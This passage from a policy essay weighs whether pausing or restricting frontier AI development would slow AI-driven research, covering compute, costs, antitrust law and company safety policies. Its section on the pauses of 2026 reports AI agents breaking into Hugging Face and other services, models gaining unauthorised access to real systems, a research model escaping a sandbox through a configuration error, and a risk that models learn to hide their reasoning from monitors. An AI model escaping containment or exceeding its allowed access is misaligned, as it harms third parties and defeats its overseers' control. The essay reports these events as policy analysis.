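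The benefit of a pause also depends on how the time is used. If research compute moves into safety work, an early month of pause lowers the hazard by 0.255, and pausing stays worthwhile until month 16.7. If all the chips serve customers instead, pausing is worthwhile only until month 14.8. These dates come from an assumed scenario, and according to the paper, the pattern could reverse if stronger models made later safety research more productive. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that a slowdown is both premature and harmful, because a government that waits until the danger is obvious may act just when a pause has stopped helping.

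### Power over who may do research

A government that can slow AI research could do so selectively, suspending a critic's training run on safety grounds while letting a supporter's continue. Some advocates of regulation share this worry, including Chan and colleagues and the AI Futures Project. The harm would also be hard to undo. If a government suspended research at three of four competing companies, and the three won in court a year later, the fourth would still have had a year of research while they were stopped. If its feedback loop were strong, its lead might keep growing.

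Smaller companies fear that even an impartial freeze would protect the leaders. David Bellamy, a scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs, told NPR that whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. He estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, thinks locked-out rivals would have to sell themselves to a leader or close.

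Better rules could answer much of this objection. A freeze preserves the six-month gap between Bellamy's institute and the leaders because it stops everyone at their current level. A ceiling on capability would stop the leaders first and let his institute reach the same level, which would take about six months at its present pace.

Some complaints are about private deals more than laws. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, objects to a "privately coordinated slowdown," and four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow development. A public law with the same terms for everyone would avoid the secrecy, but the leading companies would still keep their chips, money and customers.

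The AI company Perplexity advises scepticism whenever a company asks for rules that protect its market position. That is sensible, but companies that are behind have a commercial reason to oppose such rules, so their testimony needs the same caution. Leaving the industry alone also does not guarantee that power stays dispersed, because the leading company may extend its lead without government help if the core feedback loop is strong. The risk of abuse is therefore a better argument for giving officials narrow powers, with published reasons and quick appeals, than for giving them no power to slow research.

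### Adapting to AI in use

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose instead to let development continue and make society better at coping with it. *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes new methods (such as language models), the products built on them (such as AI code editors), early adoption, and the later adaptation of people and organisations. The effects on society depend mainly on the later stages, which have been slow for earlier technologies, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have time to notice and correct problems.

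The need for real-world testing also limits how fast products can improve. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra describes the argument that a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to fail under real conditions before its makers can fix it. Collecting those failures takes time, and few people want to be the test subjects. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, applies a similar idea to the core feedback loop, disputing that automated AI research would quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything.

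Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to restrictions on who may build powerful models. An organisation can limit what an AI system has access to, monitor it, and install a fail-safe that shuts it off. A policy that depends on nobody building a certain model fails after one leak or one defection. Resilience measures also help against existing models, which a halt on new training would leave in use.

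Slow adoption gives much less protection inside AI companies, because a developer can use a new model for its own research without persuading customers to adopt it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in an internal test, so ordinary users' caution made no difference. AI can also practise cyberattacks on computers, without the slow trials that self-driving cars need.

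According to O'Reilly, Narayanan said in 2025 that recursive self-improvement would probably follow the usual pattern. But *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote published on his and Kapoor's site, AI as Normal Technology, calls their framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. On that wording, their case for adaptation can't settle whether to slow the core loop, because it assumes the loop hasn't broken the pattern.

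Adaptation remains the better answer to many harms from AI in public use, such as fraud or badly tested products, but it takes time. If hospitals need two years to secure their computers against a new kind of attack, a one-year delay in frontier AI development gives them half the time they need. But if hospitals need the newest models to find their own weaknesses, a limit that denies them those models could leave them worse off. A slowdown that helped society adapt would need to give defenders access to the newest models, which would create another exemption that companies could exploit.

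### Is a slowdown possible at all?

Smith thinks these debates may not matter much, because he expects self-sustaining acceleration, if it is possible, to happen whatever governments do. Halving the pace of progress might postpone it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Preventing it would require a complete halt, which he doesn't believe anyone could arrange. He quotes the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that automation offers such large competitive advantages that any ban would only ensure that someone else gained them first.

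Smith thinks that sufficiently frightened governments could slow AI down, but that a delay of a few years would be of little use because safety research would fall behind as soon as the acceleration began. But two to five years is at least as much time as Amodei hopes to gain, and the purpose of the delay would be to do the research before the acceleration. Smith gives no evidence that researchers couldn't make good use of that time, though Amodei can't guarantee that they would.

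Vinge's argument also depends on the winner benefiting. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to question whether a moratorium on superintelligence runs against a state's interests, and identifies the harm from losing control as the key variable. If that harm is great enough, a state may prefer to hold back, as in Conitzer's model. The paper also cites polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Such polls show some demand for restraint, but they don't show that voters would accept higher prices or a Chinese lead to get it.

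Slowing AI development may be possible, though a permanent worldwide halt may prove impossible. But a partial slowdown could be worse than none. If only the most careful developers slowed down, the others would gain ground, and the world might reach dangerous AI only slightly later, with less careful companies in the lead.

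## Whether a restriction would weaken the loop

A rule that makes AI developers do less research slows progress, but it weakens the core loop only if it also makes each new model contribute less to later research. That depends largely on how well developers can replace what the rule takes away.

### Cutting compute

If a developer spends half of its research budget on experiments, the budget-share method of Cunningham and colleagues implies that a 1% cut in compute for experiments lowers research effort by about 0.5%. A rule that cut this compute to a tenth would then lower research effort to about 32% of its old level (one divided by the square root of ten).

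The strength of the loop doesn't change. Staff and AI researchers supply the other half of the effort, and a 1% improvement in their work still raises the total by 0.5%. Each better model therefore speeds up research by the same percentage as before, but from a lower starting point.

The cut still delays the developer, which needs about a year to return to its old level of effort if every research input then triples annually. If the loop is above the threshold, Burtsev's equations imply that the cut slows the compounding without stopping it. For example, if a loop returns 1.5 times each gain after six months, gains double about every 1.6 years at full effort and every 3.2 years at 32% of it. This example uses an invented figure for how quickly research gets harder.

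All this assumes that compute and labour can replace each other to a moderate degree. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. The result above holds if the elasticity is 1. If it is 0, every experiment needs a fixed amount of both. The table shows the effect of the same tenfold cut at several elasticities, starting from equal shares and the loop strength of 0.56 estimated earlier.

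| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort after the cut | Loop strength after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 32% | 0.56 |
| 2.58 | 46% | 0.90 |

If labour can't replace compute, making AI researchers more capable adds nothing once chips run short, and the loop breaks. If labour can easily replace compute, the developer relies more on its AI researchers after the cut, and the loop gets stronger. In that case, a developer whose loop strength began at 0.7 would end at about 1.1, above the threshold, while doing less than half as much research as before. A cut in compute could therefore slow progress now and make a later acceleration more likely.

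### Evidence on compute and labour

The first direct attempt to estimate this elasticity produced conflicting results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 company-years of data on wages, chip rental prices, staff numbers and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that decade. From how much the companies increased their compute per employee in response, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58.

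However, useful experiments have also grown larger, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation, replacing raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Under this version, AI could set off an explosion with a fixed stock of chips only if algorithms became easier to improve as they got better, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

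The data can't show which version is right. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate cited earlier, that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute that year, implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would not matter if it were constant, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, both results could be distorted, especially the one for frontier experiments. The higher figure is also sensitive to how chips are priced, and fell to 0.89 under a different method.

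If the frontier version is closer to the truth, whether a restriction would weaken the loop depends heavily on its design. A company can run more near-frontier experiments when it has more research compute, and fewer when each frontier training run is larger. A rule that shrank both research compute and training runs tenfold would therefore leave the number of such experiments unchanged. To reduce that number, the rule would have to cut research compute by a larger factor than it cut the size of training runs.

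### Discoveries that need large training runs

A cap on training compute could also weaken the link from better algorithms to more capable AI. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether past discoveries save more compute in larger training runs. They removed modern features from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. They also trained Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and older LSTMs at various sizes.

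Most individual features saved less than half the compute at any scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. By extrapolation, switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer reduced the compute needed for the training runs of 2023 by a factor of 352. On a logarithmic scale, that switch and a better balance between model size and training data together account for 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

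*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, explains that if algorithmic progress depends on scale, the gain in capability at a fixed compute budget may be much larger when that budget is large. AI researchers working under a compute cap could then make the same discoveries but gain less capability from them. They might also overlook the best ones, because a method that works well in a large run can look unremarkable in a small test.

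The evidence has limits. The models in these scaling experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so the figures for 2023 extrapolate far beyond any model the researchers trained. The experiments also don't cover discoveries made after 2023, including reasoning models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted equations to published results and found that changes in how performance scales had contributed very little to progress.

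Even if Gundlach and colleagues are right about the past, developers could adapt to a cap. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the industry may have found methods suited to large runs because its runs kept getting larger. Under a lasting cap, it would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. The cap would then weaken the loop most in the first years after it took effect.

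### Slower growth in compute

Limiting the growth of compute is a milder restriction than cutting compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the effect on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at steady exponential rates up to 2025. If experiments are the only input to better algorithms, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If human researchers also contribute and their number continues to grow as before, the time horizon's growth rate falls by about 45%.

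A check on the theory compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, which fits the theory, but only two families were tested.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than it would without the slowdown. These dates are now outdated because they assume a time horizon that doubles every seven months, while Tadepalli cites METR's newer range of four to seven months.

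The proportional effect holds for any constant loop strength below 1. The loop then multiplies the growth that comes from outside inputs by a fixed amount, so halving the growth of all those inputs would still halve progress. This relation fails above 1, a case that Whitfill and colleagues exclude by assumption. Their work is therefore good support for slowing compute growth while the loop is weak, but it doesn't show what would happen if the loop were strong.

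### Older models in research

The productivity figures used earlier allow a rough estimate of how much the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would slow research. If models gain 15 ECI points a year, the newest model that researchers may use is about 11 points behind the frontier. If, as assumed earlier, 16 points make research four times as productive, research runs at about 38% of the productivity it would have with a frontier model. If models gain 30 points a year, the gap is 22.5 points and productivity falls to about 14%. The table adds the lower productivity gains from METR's survey.

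| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Productivity at 15 points a year | Productivity at 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 38% | 14% |
| 2 times | 61% | 38% |
| 1.4 times | 79% | 62% |

These percentages are calculated from uncertain inputs and probably overstate the effect on research, but in every row the rule causes a larger loss when progress is faster.

Overall progress would slow less than research would. The rule doesn't limit the growth of training compute, and at the growth rates used earlier, better algorithms supply only about two-fifths of the yearly gain in capability. Slower progress also narrows the gap between the newest model and the newest permitted one, which makes the rule less restrictive.

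Assuming both effects and the fourfold figure, progress would be about 12 points a year instead of 15, by a rough calculation. In the faster case, if the extra speed comes entirely from better algorithms, progress would fall from 30 points a year to about 16. The rule would therefore remove most of an acceleration but slow the ordinary pace by only a fifth.

A restriction that delays the use of new models in research would lengthen the loop's cycle but not permanently weaken the loop, because every model eventually becomes available. If each gain leads to another 1.5 times as large, lengthening the cycle from six months to 15 means that gains can double every 26 months at best, compared with every ten months.

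A fixed ceiling would weaken the loop more. The AI Futures Project mentions a rule that bars any model above a set capability from AI research and never raises the limit, though it thinks a country acting alone could realistically set only a fairly high limit. Models above it would add nothing to AI research, so the core loop would break at that point.

Developers could still run more copies of the permitted models, but tasks that only people can do would limit the gain. With the value Tadepalli uses for how poorly research tasks substitute for one another, the limit is about six times what the staff could do alone if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90% of them. A government that waited to impose a ceiling until AI could do most of the work would gain very little from it.

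### How work gets around a rule

A rule that covers only some developers may move research to the others. In the earlier example, two developers each have an internal loop of 0.8, and their combined strength is 1.1 because each passes gains to the other. If a rule halves one developer's internal loop, the combined strength falls to 0.96. But if the other developer hires the displaced researchers and its internal loop rises to 1.0, the combined strength rises to 1.12. The same could happen between countries, though slower American companies would give Chinese ones less to copy.

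Sharing results can speed up AI progress more than a cut in research effort slows it. In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, three developers share results freely, and none has a self-amplifying loop of its own. They move from broadly competent AI to far stronger AI in 2.8 years, even though their research effort is a fifth below the reference level. Developers that share little take 6.1 years at the full reference effort. This result counts against rules that require companies to publish more of their research.

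Companies could also prepare before a rule takes effect. A developer with a few months' notice could have its newest model produce a large stock of training data, then use that data after the model is barred from research. The stock is finite, so this would not restore the loop, but it could pass some of the model's abilities to its successors. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If so, long notice could weaken a rule, and the rule should cover data made from the day it is announced.

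Mislabelling capability work as safety research would do more damage under some rules than others. Under the proposed division of compute, it would raise the level of effort. If it doubled capability research's effective share of compute from 5% to 10%, effort would rise by about 41%, assuming effort grows with the square root of compute. Under the nine-month rule, if a tenth of capability research used the newest models under a safety label, productivity would rise from 38% to 44% in the slower case and from 14% to 23% in the faster one. The loophole would therefore have a larger effect in the faster case, where the rule is needed most.

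People can also reduce the compute needed to run the permitted models, and the nine-month rule doesn't limit the number of copies. Based on the older studies cited earlier, a one-point increase in a model's ECI score helps research about as much as running 16% to 35% more copies. A developer could then make up for an 11-point gap by running about 5 to 29 times as many copies of the older model. If its staff cut the compute needed per copy to a third each year, the developer could run that many on the same chips after about 1.5 to 3 years.

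Running more copies of a model doesn't let it do tasks beyond its ability. But in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, efficiency limited acceleration more than capability did, so developers may most need copies that take less compute to run. An age limit on models would be harder to get around if it came with a cap on the compute used to run AI researchers.

### Compute stored up during a halt

If companies keep buying chips during a halt, they will have far more compute when it ends. The AI Futures Project calls this "dry tinder" for a very fast takeoff. Chips that serve customers during the halt add to the danger if their owners can switch them to training.

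If the stock of chips keeps tripling every year, a developer could train with nine times as much compute after a two-year halt, which by the ECI relation adds about 14 points. After a five-year halt, it could train with 243 times as much, which adds about 36 points, more than twice the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Most of this progress would have arrived gradually without a halt. The danger is that society would have to deal with several years of progress in the few months that a large training run takes.

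The stock would probably grow more slowly than that, because without better models to sell, companies would earn less and have less reason to buy chips. If the stock grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, a five-year halt would store up about 13 points.

The jump would be larger if researchers had found algorithms that needed more compute than the halt allowed. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals compute multiplied by the lower of compute and algorithmic quality. If both start at 100, in invented units, capability is 10,000. If algorithms improve to 1,000 during the halt, capability stays at 10,000. If compute then rises to 1,000, capability reaches a million, compared with 100,000 under the old algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues doubt, however, that researchers would look for such algorithms under a compute limit or be able to confirm that they worked.

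More compute could also strengthen the loop. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a tenfold increase in compute for experiments would raise a loop strength of 0.56 to about 1.02, because AI researchers could test their ideas. Lifting a compute restriction is therefore most dangerous under the same conditions in which imposing it weakens the loop most. The burst would fade if the loop strength stayed below 1, but if it rose above 1, progress would keep accelerating from a higher starting point.

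For an international halt, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction." Both countries would lose their chips if the agreement broke down, so neither could gain by ending it to get ahead. Its scenario also includes converting existing chips so that they can run models but not train them. It thinks a destruction mechanism matters less for a national rule, which it doesn't expect to last long. Even so, one year of tripled compute would store up about seven points.

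Governments could also restart training in stages. A limit on training compute that tripled each year would spread the release of a ninefold backlog over two years. This wastes no hardware, but it works only if governments keep enforcing the limit after the halt ends. Destroying or converting chips would help even if the agreement collapsed, as long as it happened before the collapse or neither country could prevent it.

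## Costs, competition and the limits of voluntary restraint

Any restriction strong enough to weaken the feedback loop would cost money, including for companies whose leaders say they want a slowdown. *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026), an AFP explainer published by Geo News, reports that hundreds of billions of dollars in investment are at stake and that no leading company is willing to ease off alone. How much a company would lose depends on which work it has to stop and which other companies have to stop too.

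### Who would pay

A halt on use would immediately cut off AI companies' income, but a halt on training would not, and might even increase it, because chips that used to run experiments could serve customers. A training halt would instead lower the companies' market value, since investors are paying partly for models that don't exist yet. The $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic hoped for, according to Salvaggio, assumes large future profits.

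A simple example separates these costs. Suppose a company takes in $50 billion a year, spends $25 billion on serving customers and $40 billion on research, and so loses $15 billion. Investors still value it at $1 trillion because they expect large profits later, which they discount at 12% a year. A one-year halt that delays all those profits by a year reduces their present value to $1,000 billion ÷ 1.12, or $893 billion. If $30 billion of the research budget pays for compute, and the company can resell half of that compute at cost, it recovers $15 billion. In the last row of the table, the company halts alone and its rivals permanently take a third of its later profits. (All these inputs are invented.)

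| One-year halt | Change in that year's cash | Change in value of later profits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies stop training and resell compute | +$15bn | −$107bn | −$92bn |
| All companies stop training and leave research chips idle | 0 | −$107bn | −$107bn |
| All companies stop training and use | −$50bn | −$107bn | −$157bn |
| One company stops training and resells compute | +$15bn | −$405bn | −$390bn |

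About three-quarters of the loss in the last row comes from stopping alone. The loss also depends on how long the halt lasts. A two-week delay would cost this company about $4 billion, or 0.4% of its value, if no customers left. A ten-year halt would cut the value of its later profits by two-thirds. Even if it dropped all research spending and earned $25 billion a year from its old models during the halt, it would lose more than half its value.

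Shareholders, including staff paid partly in shares, would bear most of this cost. Chip makers would lose orders from customers who no longer needed to expand. Data centre owners would keep collecting rent as long as their tenants could pay.

AI companies would struggle to pass the loss on to users. Once models stopped improving, rivals that caught up would compete mainly on price, so prices would be more likely to fall than rise. Users would mainly lose the benefits of better models, which the previous calculations of lives and income were meant to measure.

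### Why a company that wants a slowdown may not begin one

When Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in September, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly supported him. Geo News reports that the only concrete measure from Anthropic and OpenAI at that point was to admit independent observers. AFP asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google whether they were discussing coordination, and none immediately replied.

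Automated research makes it riskier for a company to be the first to pause. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that if OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month. But a competitor whose AI did all of its research might complete several months' worth of work in that time and keep pulling ahead afterward. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for each day its human researchers work. Whether the gap would keep growing depends on how strong the core loop is. A stronger loop also makes a pause look more urgent, so the companies with the most reason to pause on safety grounds would also have the most to lose by pausing alone.

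Some critics doubt that safety is the motive. The entrepreneur Brian Roemmele called Amodei's essay "the IPO story in essay form," because Anthropic was expected to go public within weeks. Several private-equity figures accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would cement its lead. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, said the company faced "massive product-liability exposure" if its products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

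All of these motives could coexist with a sincere fear of the technology, and none of them shows that a slowdown would be a mistake. A company's written commitments are better evidence than its motives of what it will do when restraint becomes expensive.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework for which safeguards its models need. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this statement, and Rodriguez paraphrases the line as permission to cut corners because someone else has.

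The full clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is narrower. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the other developer has acted in this way. It may then relax its safeguards only in the same capability area, and only if it judges that doing so won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

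These conditions would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. If its safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 60%, OpenAI could in principle lower its own rate to 61%. The condition on overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself, also becomes easier to meet as rivals behave worse, because a second dangerous system adds less harm when anyone can already use the first. OpenAI didn't cite the clause in its August and September posts about slowing Astra, so the clause hasn't been an obstacle to restraint so far.

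Anthropic's change went further. The changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the earlier policy included a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards." Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever others do, and with more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone.

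Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available before those studies finished. Second, governments had become less interested in regulating AI. Third, one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards needed for later models, such as security against the most capable state hackers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer).

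The new policy still promises delays, but they depend on where rivals stand. The promises apply to a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines for now as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
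| All relevant rivals have strong safeguards | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds them |
| One rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of the promises to delay applies in a close race where one rival is careless, the situation that most worries people who want a slowdown. The second promise also requires strong evidence about every competitor, and companies rarely disclose that much. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, still lists an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

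Anthropic reasonably worries that if careful companies pause, careless ones will take the lead, but the company acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" when it gave up the stricter promise. If every developer reasons the same way, each will wait for the others, as in Conitzer's second game, where developers keep racing although all of them would prefer joint restraint. The conditions may already matter if Cotra is right that Anthropic has passed its policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration.

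### The pauses of 2026

Both companies nevertheless paused some of their work in 2026. Most pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. The tasks, tools and scoring rules make up a training environment.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Trigger | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its working training environments | Testing and repair of those environments | Faults were appearing faster than staff could review them | After about a month |
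| OpenAI, after the July attack | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Other research and customer products | The attack on Hugging Face | After two weeks |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | The same attack and concern about Astra's hacking ability | When new safety and security requirements were in place |
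| Anthropic, around August | Higher-risk training environments and some cybersecurity tests | Other training environments | Claude models had broken into real computer systems | Mostly after several weeks; some environments were still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal inference with frontier models | Security tests by AI agents | A research model reached the internet | On 1 October, after 11 days |

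OpenAI first responded to the Hugging Face attack by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff then checked each kind of work before letting it resume, starting with safety research. According to Fortune (2026), the agents had also broken into four other services, which OpenAI didn't name.

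OpenAI had a separate reason to slow down after deciding on 7 August that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of such a model, not only before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. OpenAI's earlier rule therefore affected its behaviour, even though no regulator enforced it.

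The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra had reached the Critical level but that its safeguards were good enough for release. Some small experimental runs were still on hold.

The September pause has also ended. Before it, a model in a training environment meant to have no internet access had used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for other escape routes. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying the agents found vulnerabilities "in almost every one" of the services it had left connected for purposes such as logging. OpenAI patched the flaws and resumed training without internet access, which it intends to keep blocked until it has adequate safeguards. The Tribune's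 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's claim that the agents found no route they could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce the restart until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That delay was twice as long as the pause itself. Outsiders had no chance to question the decision before it took effect.

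Anthropic's spring measures began before any of the summer's incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them and had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which may teach them to hide that reasoning. During the April freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Around the same time, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back, and most had done so by early summer.

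These steps sacrificed speed, but they didn't prevent Anthropic's models from gaining unauthorised access to real systems through a badly configured outside test environment, which the company disclosed in July. It then paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, along with riskier training environments. It resumed most of this work after adding a classifier that monitors for escape attempts.

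Neither company appears to have waited for the other. After OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused riskier training environments for several weeks. The two pauses probably overlapped, but each company was responding to failures of its own systems. Axios wrote that "neither is stopping" its wider work.

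The pauses show that competition does not make all unilateral restraint impossible, but they are much weaker evidence that a company would hold back for a year. Each pause was partial and ended when the company itself was satisfied with the repairs, and the longest lasted weeks or about a month. In the earlier example, a two-week delay cost the company 0.4% of its value, while pausing alone for a year cost it 39%.

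Permanent safeguards could create more competitive pressure than these short stops. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its security work and estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, monitoring all inference would reduce the amount a company can run by about 17%. A competitor that skipped the monitoring would have that advantage for as long as the safeguard lasted, rather than for two weeks.

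### Why joint restraint is legally risky

Companies could limit their losses from a pause by agreeing to pause together, but competition law is an obstacle. American law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products resembles one. A safety motive may not be a defence, since in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

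Under the scheme that Alaga and Schuett propose, one developer's failed safety test would lead other developers to pause related work too. They describe four versions and name antitrust law as an important obstacle, though the legal risk probably differs between versions. In the first, each developer decides for itself under public pressure, so no agreement is needed. In the second, the developers agree on the conditions in advance, which exposes them to the most antitrust risk. In the third, one auditor tests everyone's models, but the developers still agree to pause if any model fails. The fourth makes testing and pausing a legal duty, so companies would be obeying the law instead of making an agreement with each other.

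Whatever its merits, the lawsuit by four consumers over an alleged agreement to slow development shows that the legal risk is real. The suit could also discourage harmless cooperation. Two companies that compared training schedules to avoid a race might create evidence against themselves even if they never agreed to anything. Anthropic indirectly acknowledges the problem when it calls for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing across the industry.

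Congress could exempt safety agreements from competition law, though a broad exemption would let leading developers protect their position. A safer exemption would cover only agreements on the training and internal use of models above a stated capability, and those agreements would need public terms and be open to any developer. It would forbid discussion of prices and customers, require a regulator's approval and expire unless Congress renewed it. The fourth version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme would be simpler because it would impose a legal duty on developers, so they would not need a private agreement or an exemption for one.

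### What could change the incentives

Liability, which Sacks mentioned as a criticism, also gives a company a reason to take more care. In the example above, a two-week delay costs about $4 billion. A company that would have to pay for a $100 billion cyberattack would gain from the delay if waiting lowered the chance of that attack by more than about four percentage points. Without liability, the victims would bear that loss and the company would have less reason to wait.

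Liability works best when a court can trace the harm to a company and the company can afford to pay for it. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, so potential claimants already exist. But no company can pay more than it is worth, and nobody could sue after a loss of control that killed everyone. Liability alone would therefore give companies too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes.

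Compulsory insurance would make developers pay for some of the risk before any harm occurred. An insurer could charge less to a company that delayed using a new model until outside assessors had tested it. However, insurers have hardly any past claims on which to base prices, and they would probably cap their cover at far less than the damage from a catastrophe.

Customers have some influence too. A bank or hospital could refuse to buy from a developer that hasn't had its models independently tested. But many customers want the strongest model available, and the people harmed may not be customers, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

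A common rule deals most directly with the disadvantage of going first. In the example, it reduces the cost of a one-year training halt from $390 billion to $92 billion. Because of the remaining cost, even a company that supports common rules has a reason to argue for weak ones.

Until such a rule exists, companies could make promises that take effect when their rivals make the same ones. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is a partial model, but it depends on evidence that Anthropic may never see. An assessor with access to every frontier developer could confirm whether the conditions were met without revealing one company's secrets to another. Each company would still have to make its promise independently, or the arrangement would again raise problems under competition law.

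## Whether governments would act and keep to it

A company that fears being the first to accept limits needs a government to impose them on its rivals too. Most Americans seem to want government action. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% of US adults polled by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research between 24 and 28 September 2026 said AI was developing too fast, while 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. YouGov (2026) found almost the same share saying "too fast", 65%, around the start of June.

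The two polls differ more in their party breakdowns. In YouGov's, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By late September the split was 76% to 54% (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). Different samples and wording may explain the wider gap. But some Republicans may have followed President Trump, who dismissed calls for more regulation. If so, the cross-party majority is less secure than it appears from the headline figure.

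### What voters would give up

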